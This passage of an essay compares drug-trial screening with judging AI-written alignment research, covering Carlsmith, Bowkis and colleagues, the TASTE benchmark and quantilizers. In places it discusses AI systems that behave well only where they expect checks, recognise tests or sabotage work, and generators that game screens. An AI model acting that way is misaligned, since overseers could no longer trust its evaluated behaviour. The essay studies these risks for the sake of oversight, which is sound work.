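In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, explains why some research is much harder to check than a kernel. He distinguishes three kinds of work. In "number-go-up" research, researchers try to improve a measured quantity, as in both Anthropic studies. In "normal science", they ask less precise questions, such as whether an experiment was informative or a theory fits the data, but experiments and mathematics have helped scientists agree on many answers. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting how future AI systems will behave, people have to rely mostly on thinking about the arguments, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

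Carlsmith also separates evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A long, consistent alibi convinces an investigator partly because an ordinary person would struggle to invent so much consistent detail. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a well-argued research proposal is good evidence of quality only if it is hard to argue well for weak ideas. A generator that makes any idea sound convincing raises the false positive rate of everyone who judges proposals by reading them.

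Evidence about the process that produced a piece of work can partly replace evidence about the work itself. Carlsmith suggests, for example, training an AI system on problems that people can easily check, then testing it on somewhat harder ones that they can still check. Good results give some reason to trust the system on problems that nobody can check. This reasoning fails if the system behaves well only where it predicts that someone will check.

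Carlsmith is generally optimistic about experimental alignment research, which he regards as normal science. He hopes that AI systems can do much of it and so improve the tools for judging conceptual work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried, even about AI systems that are not deliberately sabotaging anything. They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

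Bowkis and colleagues argue that experiments do not remove the need for judgment in alignment research. An experiment can measure how often a model lies in a test, but someone must still judge what that implies about a more capable model when lying could cause a catastrophe. Training agents on human approval makes this harder, because the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones reviewers fail to notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that people do not expect. They imagine an agent that names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model under test.

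The other main concern is how people combine many results into one judgement of safety. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of clearing an unsafe model. If their errors are independent, all ten will clear it about six times in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that the studies share a mistaken assumption that makes them all clear any model, the unsafe model passes at least 10% of the time. Research agents built from one AI model have the same training, so they are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce so many studies that nobody notices the shared assumptions.

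Chen and colleagues reply that their work avoids much of this danger because benchmark scores, not fallible people's judgments, determine whether a method works. This is fair for each individual score, but people chose the benchmarks, and the prompt-injection experiment shows how much can depend on that choice. Carlsmith, who is optimistic, and Bowkis and colleagues, who are worried, disagree mainly about how often later experiments will correct such choices before anyone relies on them.

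### Could an AI model screen research proposals?

If agents can write thousands of proposals, researchers will want a quick way to decide which to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) measured whether AI models can predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5.

At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Revised judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix, but more came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what was important.

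The final benchmark has 92 pairs in which a confident rater scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that rater on 77% of them. Claude Fable 5 did best among the AI models, with 60%, and the other models' scores were within the range that guessing could produce.

Even the 60% is uncertain, because if all 19 models tested on the benchmark had guessed independently, the highest score would have averaged about 60%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. But both comparisons use the same 92 pairs, which involve only 50 proposals.

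Suppose that the 60% is right and that someone uses the model as a screen. If two scores are jointly normal with correlation r, they rank a random pair in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

A rate of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 with the researchers' preferences, not with true value. This figure is probably too high, because the benchmark includes only pairs with a clear preference. Nobody has measured how well the researchers' preferences correlate with true value. If that correlation were 0.5, and the model tracked value only by predicting those preferences, its predictive validity would be about 0.15. The proposal it ranked highest out of 100 would then be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.25 for a screen with a validity of 0.5.

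Claude Opus 4.6 had also selected the proposals over several rounds, keeping those it judged best in each batch. Because this restricted the range of quality, on unselected proposals the models might do better and the researchers might agree more.

Baig and colleagues intend the benchmark as a held-out test for methods that try to improve a model's research judgement. Repeated use would weaken the test, and even a perfect score would mean only that a model agrees with researchers who have read a proposal. The researchers in Si and colleagues' study had also read the proposals, and they overrated the AI ideas until they saw the results.

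### What would count as a phase III trial?

A phase III trial tests a drug against a comparison group in the kind of patients who would take it. The equivalent for a kernel is running it in real software. For a training method, developers could train two copies of a production model, one with the method and one without, and compare them in ordinary use. Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was a step in this direction, but it measured accuracy on a set of helpfulness judgements, which is closer to a laboratory result than to a measure of how a deployed model behaves.

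Si and colleagues' study is the closest equivalent so far for research ideas, because people carried out the ideas, but its final measure was still a reviewer's rating. It may take years to learn whether a finding holds up and whether other researchers can build on it, and for conceptual research there may be no experiment that would settle the question.

Dangerous behaviour is hardest to test in this way, particularly if it is rare. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent test conversations, the tester can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in a thousand. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million conversations without a failure. At that rate, a widely used model could misbehave a thousand times in a billion conversations.

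The tests must also resemble real use, and a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that made their larger models more aware of being tested.

Bowkis and colleagues see a more basic obstacle, which is that nobody can safely give a highly capable AI system the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it does. A drug trial can expose a few thousand volunteers to a risk and stop early if too many die, as happened with the heart drugs. AI researchers instead have to test weaker models or harmless imitations of the situation, and then judge how far the results carry over. That judgement is itself one of the hard-to-supervise tasks, and no later test checks it before the system is in use.

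## How screens and later tests can be made more informative

Before a laboratory can improve a screen, it has to find out how often the screen is wrong, which it cannot learn from only the candidates that passed. Suppose a screen passes 200 of 1,000 candidates, and a reliable later test finds that 60 of the 200 are good. Those results would be the same whether the 800 rejected candidates included no good ones or 240. If there were none, the screen found every good candidate in the pool. If there were 240, then 30% of both groups are good, and the screen did no better than picking 200 candidates at random.

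### Testing some of the rejects

The laboratory can tell these cases apart by sending some randomly chosen rejects to the later test. Suppose it tests 80 of the 800 rejects and 4 are good. That suggests there are about 40 good candidates among all the rejects and about 100 in the whole pool. The screen's true positive rate is then about 60% (60 of 100), and its false positive rate is about 16% (140 of 900).

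With so few tests, the 95% interval for the number of good rejects runs from about 11 to 98. Across that range, the false positive rate stays between 15% and 17%, but the true positive rate could be from 38% to 85%. The 80 extra tests therefore give a much more precise estimate of the share of bad candidates the screen passes than of the share of good candidates it rejects.

The second rate is even harder to measure when good candidates are rare. In the base case, only 20 of the 9,425 rejects were good, so a laboratory would have to test about 470 of them to expect to find one. It can reduce that number by sampling near misses more heavily and giving each of them less weight in the calculation.

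A laboratory can measure how optimization has affected its screen by comparing optimized candidates with a random sample made before the generator received any of the screen's scores. In the running example, the generator raised the share of bad candidates that pass the screen from 5% to 50%. The laboratory would notice that the screen now passes half of all candidates instead of 6%, but this could also mean that the candidates had become much better. To find out, it can send 200 random candidates from before optimization and 200 from after to the later test, whatever their screen scores. About 198 in each group will be bad. The screen will have passed about 10 of the older bad candidates and 99 of the newer ones, a difference far too large to be chance.

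This method compares the screen with the later test, not with true value, so it cannot reveal errors that the two share. It is also unusable when the later test is dangerous, as it would be if a drug company gave patients a random sample of the molecules that poisoned its laboratory animals.

### Judging a test before the results are in

Drug companies therefore have to judge many tests indirectly. Scannell and colleagues recommend that evaluators ask four things about a disease model:

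- how closely its biology matches the human disease
- whether its doses, timing and measurements match those of the later trials
- whether the experiments are sound, for example randomized, blinded and large enough
- for which diseases and treatments its results are likely to hold, which they call its *domains of validity*

Animal studies of a stroke drug can mislead if the animals are treated much sooner after a stroke than the patients in human trials. In 19 published animal studies of the drug tirilazad, the median delay between the stroke and treatment was 10 minutes. In the human trials, which failed, it was five hours. Comparing the protocols would have exposed the problem, although the important difference is easier to pick out once the outcome is known.

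Ideally, independent experts describe what a good model of the disease would look like before they score any, so that they cannot adjust the criteria to suit a favourite. Scannell and colleagues also want evaluators to estimate the model's correlation with results in patients and give a range, because a score of four out of five can mean different things to different people. For Alzheimer's disease, they expect an expert to need several weeks to adapt the criteria and another week or two for each rodent model. This work would cost much less than phase II, which averages $21 million.

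Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 brochures that companies wrote for doctors running phase I trials. Fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model, and none discussed the alternatives.

Scannell and colleagues did not test whether the models that score well on their criteria predict better. They suggest designing an assessment with one set of old projects and checking it on another. Where many drugs for a disease have already been through human trials, a laboratory can instead run those drugs through its model to measure predictive validity directly, and use the results to set the pass mark. This method can be expensive, and it requires drugs that differ widely in how well they work, so it is of little use for assessing efficacy models for a disease in which every drug has failed.

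### Tests that predict better

The history of antibiotics suggests how much a more valid test can help. In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk discovered Prontosil, the first of the sulfa drugs, after testing perhaps several hundred dyes, partly on infected mice. Decades later, GSK ran 67 screening campaigns against bacterial targets, each testing up to 500,000 compounds, and found no broad-spectrum antibiotic worth testing in people. Scannell and colleagues think many compounds that worked on isolated proteins could not build up inside living bacteria, whereas a drug that cured a mouse had probably done so. GSK's task was harder because it wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, but researchers had found such drugs from the 1940s to the 1960s with methods like Domagk's.

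A newer example is the Liver-Chip, a small device in which human liver cells live in channels of flowing fluid. It is meant to catch drugs that damage people's livers but that animal studies miss. *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of 27 drugs on 870 chips, run by staff who did not know which drug was which. Among the 18 drugs tested on cells from two donors, the chip flagged 13 of the 15 toxic ones, a *sensitivity* of 87%, and none of the three non-toxic ones, a *specificity* of 100%. The toxic drugs had all passed animal testing, so the 87% was measured among survivors of earlier tests, as the odds rule requires.

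Three non-toxic drugs are too few to establish the specificity. A chip that wrongly flagged half of all safe drugs would still clear all three one time in eight. The sensitivity estimate is probably a little too high, because Ewart and colleagues chose the threshold that caught the most toxic drugs in this set without flagging a safe one. With a threshold and calculation method published earlier, the chip caught 12 of the 15, or 80%. Spheroids, small clumps of liver cells that companies already use, caught only 47% of toxic drugs. But this comparison favours the chip, because spheroids were already known to predict eight of the study's toxic drugs poorly.

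Ewart and colleagues also write that a drug that tests toxic on the chip has a roughly 87% probability of being toxic in people. That claim confuses sensitivity with predictive value. If a tenth of the drugs tested were toxic and the chip wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones, only about half of the flagged drugs would be toxic.

Their economic model follows Scannell and Bosley in making trial failures depend on the quality of both the candidates and the decisions about them. Liver damage accounts for 13% of safety-related trial failures, so catching 87% of the drugs that cause it would keep about 11% of toxic drugs out of trials. In the model, this raises the value of a typical set of drug projects by 2.8% after the cost of the chips. Across worldwide spending on small-molecule drugs, that is a gain of about $3 billion a year. The model does not count safe drugs that the chip might wrongly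 stop. Many of the researchers work for Emulate, the company that makes the chip.

### Human genetics as a screen

Human genetics can help with a different fault, choosing the wrong target. If people who inherit a less active version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may help treat that disease. This evidence comes from people, so it does not depend on how well an animal model imitates the disease.

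*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared drug programmes with and without genetic evidence linking the target to the disease. Programmes with such evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market, and 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from inherited diseases caused by a single gene. The advantage was usually largest in phases II and III, which test efficacy. Genetic evidence may also help predict side effects. *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs* (Minikel and Nelson, 2025) found that a side effect was twice as likely if genetic evidence linked the drug's target to a similar trait.

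Genetic evidence is better used to favour some drug programmes than to reject the rest. Only about 5% of active programmes have it. If those programmes succeed 2.6 times as often as others, they account for only about 12% of successes, so a company that required genetic support would give up most of the drugs that would succeed. The evidence is also easy for competitors to find, and Scannell and colleagues warn that companies crowd around the same targets.

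Researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun, so the 2.6 may not apply to companies that use genetics to choose their targets. However, King, Davis and Degner (2019) found in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* that evidence from single-gene diseases did predict later approvals. The size of the advantage also depends on which trial records researchers use. In *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) got 2.63 with the same trial data as Minikel and colleagues and 2.92 with a single, carefully curated public database, but 1.52 when they pooled several public databases. A larger share of programmes in the pooled data counted as successes, which by itself shrinks the ratio. Kostiuk and colleagues also think the pooled data are less precise about which disease each drug was meant to treat.

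### AstraZeneca's five Rs

The drug company AstraZeneca tried to improve many of its decisions at once. After reviewing its projects from 2005 to 2010, it adopted a framework of five "Rs", which *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) lists as the right target, patient, tissue, safety and commercial potential. The share of drug candidates selected for development that reached the end of phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* gives an industry average of 6%.

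A company that reforms after an unusually bad period will often improve anyway, because some of its bad results were bad luck. That could explain a return to the industry's 6%, but probably not a rise to 19%. *Six decades of evidence* points out that AstraZeneca changed its target validation, biomarkers, patient selection and safety assessment, among other things, so the rise does not show which changes helped. The projects may also have been easier than most. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. A fairer comparison would be with similar projects run in the same years without the framework.

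Scannell and Singh describe a narrower approach at Vertex, which develops drugs for cystic fibrosis. A single faulty chloride channel causes the disease, so Vertex could test whether a drug restored the channel in patients' cells. The same channel controls the salt in sweat, and a fall in sweat chloride within days predicted better lung function later. The approach worked because researchers understood the cause of the disease unusually well.

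### What a better test is worth

Companies may spend too little on better tests because their usual way of valuing a drug ignores how good the tests are. They multiply the eventual reward by the probability of passing every stage, then subtract the expected costs. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, object that this probability combines the chance that a good drug passes correctly with the chance that a bad one passes by mistake. If two drugs are equally likely to pass phase II, the usual method gives them the same value, even if one trial uses a noisy measure of symptoms and the other a precise measure closely tied to the cause of the disease. Passing the more precise trial is much better evidence that a drug works.

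A three-part model separates a drug test's measured result, the result the test would give without random error, and the drug's true capacity for technical and commercial success. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between the error-free result and that true capacity. In one example, a drug has a 39% chance of passing a trial regardless of the trial's validity, but a drug that passes has a 2.3% chance of being a worthwhile investment if validity is zero and about 5.7% if it is perfect.

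Mellnik and Scannell then link four stages, from preclinical research to approval, by updating the estimate of a drug's true capacity after each stage and carrying it into the next. A drug starts with about a 5% chance of being worthwhile. It has a 7.6% chance of passing every stage, and a drug that passes them all has a 38% chance of being worthwhile. A company can value a better test by multiplying the increase in this final probability by the value of a worthwhile drug. For example, if the test raises the probability by one percentage point and a worthwhile drug is worth $1 billion, the test is worth $10 million for each drug that passes every stage.

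Mellnik and Scannell chose their settings to match typical pass rates and did not check the resulting prices against real projects. Their model connects the stages only through the drug's true capacity, so it treats the tests' errors as independent and would overprice a new test that repeats an old one's mistakes. Even if the price were correct, a company might not invest in a better test, because competitors can often benefit from it without paying, whereas new molecules are protected by patents.

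### Later tests with different errors

A later test with lower validity in the whole pool can be more useful than one with higher validity if its errors are independent of the screen's. Suppose a screen with a validity of 0.5 keeps the top 1% of candidates. Among the survivors, a later test with a whole-pool validity of 0.6 that shares the screen's errors, so that the two correlate at 0.7, has a validity of only 0.43. A test with a whole-pool validity of 0.5 and independent errors has a validity of 0.45 in the same group.

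A laboratory can check for shared errors by running the same compounds through both tests, which Scannell and colleagues call *cross-calibration*. If it already knows how well those compounds work in people, it can calculate how strongly the two tests' errors correlate. Scannell and colleagues apply this idea to a dispute about cancer tests that use different collections of cell lines. Critics say the tests often disagree, while supporters say they agree well. Pooling the results would be more useful if the critics are right, as long as each test has some validity of its own.

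Tests built from similar materials often miss the same things. At the earlier threshold, the Liver-Chip missed three toxic drugs that spheroids also missed, so running both tests would not have caught them. Both tests contain only liver cells, while the damage may involve other tissues.

A new test that makes different errors from the screen still adds little if it has little validity. Genetic studies often link a disease to a stretch of DNA near several genes, and researchers must work out which gene matters. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this against the results of past drug programmes. Choosing the nearest gene multiplied the odds of approval by 3.8, and using a machine-learning score multiplied them by 3.4. Choosing a gene because the variants linked to the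 disease also seemed to affect the gene's activity did not predict approval. When this method picked a gene other than the nearest one, only one target in 34 had led to an approved drug.

A second AI judge from the same family may add little because it probably has similar training. Suppose two judges each have a validity of 0.6. The average of their scores has a validity of 0.73 if their errors are independent, but only 0.62 if their errors correlate at 0.8. Retraining a model on new data may not reduce this correlation either, as Bastani and colleagues showed with the refugee placements. Changing the kind of evidence helps more, for instance by carrying out a research idea instead of asking another judge to read the proposal.

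Scoring on several benchmarks at once can help if the benchmarks have different weaknesses, though tests with more varied errors usually cost more to run. Dual-track screening relies mainly on evidence that applicants cannot easily manipulate.

### Stopping early

A laboratory that cannot improve its tests can still optimize less against them. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, the gain in true value changes little near its peak. If the peak comes at 1,000 answers, choosing among about 120 still gives 96% of the maximum gain, and choosing among 11 gives 75%. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses little of the gain when overoptimization is a danger.

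Screening fewer candidates loses more value when true value keeps rising with the score, as it does in the normal model of a fixed pool. In that model, screening 100 candidates instead of 10,000 lowers the winner's expected value by about a third.

A developer can find the peak by sending occasional samples to the later test and stopping when the results no longer improve. The peak may differ between systems, as Raychev and colleagues found with story-writing models of different sizes. Frequent checks turn the later test into another target for optimization. A gate designed for reuse can limit this, and SIREN can estimate performance on fresh questions after the search ends.

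### Sampling among good-enough candidates

Another approach is to choose at random among the high-scoring candidates instead of taking the top scorer. AI researchers call this a *quantilizer*. If a share f of the pool has a flaw that inflates scores, a random choice from the top share q has at most about an f/q chance of being flawed, however large the inflation. For example, if one candidate in 1,000 is flawed, a random choice from the top 1% has at most about a 10% chance of being flawed.

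The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 candidates, in which the flaw adds 10 points to a candidate's score but nothing to its value.

| Share of candidates with the flaw | Expected value of the top scorer | Random choice from the top 1% | Random choice from the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Sampling from the top 1% of candidates does better than taking the top scorer when the flaw is rare, but it gives up a lot of value when the flaw is absent. Once 1% of candidates have the flaw, they fill almost the whole top 1%, and sampling from it is nearly worthless. A generator that learns to produce the flaw can therefore make this sampling fail unless the laboratory samples from a much larger group.

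The top scorer still does fairly well in the last row only because every flaw adds the same amount to the score. If the flaws varied enormously in size, the top scorer would be the candidate with the largest flaw, and its expected value would be close to zero. A random choice from the top 10% would still have an expected value of 1.6.

Sampling can also help a laboratory choose which candidates to send to a later test. If 1% of the pool had the flaw, nearly all of the top 100 scorers would have it, and even a perfect later test could not find a good candidate outside that group. A random 100 from the top 1,000 would include about 90 without the flaw.

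Less drastic rules lower suspicious scores before choosing the best candidate. Huang's rule makes an allowance for uncertain scores, and *From Curiosity to Caution* penalizes unfamiliar answers. These rules lose less than random sampling does when the scores are mostly right, but a penalty for unfamiliarity can eliminate a good candidate because it is unusual.

In the safety audits by Chen and colleagues, the method in the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner. This is indirect evidence that choosing a method at random from the top half might have worked nearly as well as choosing the winner, though the audits covered too few methods to be sure.
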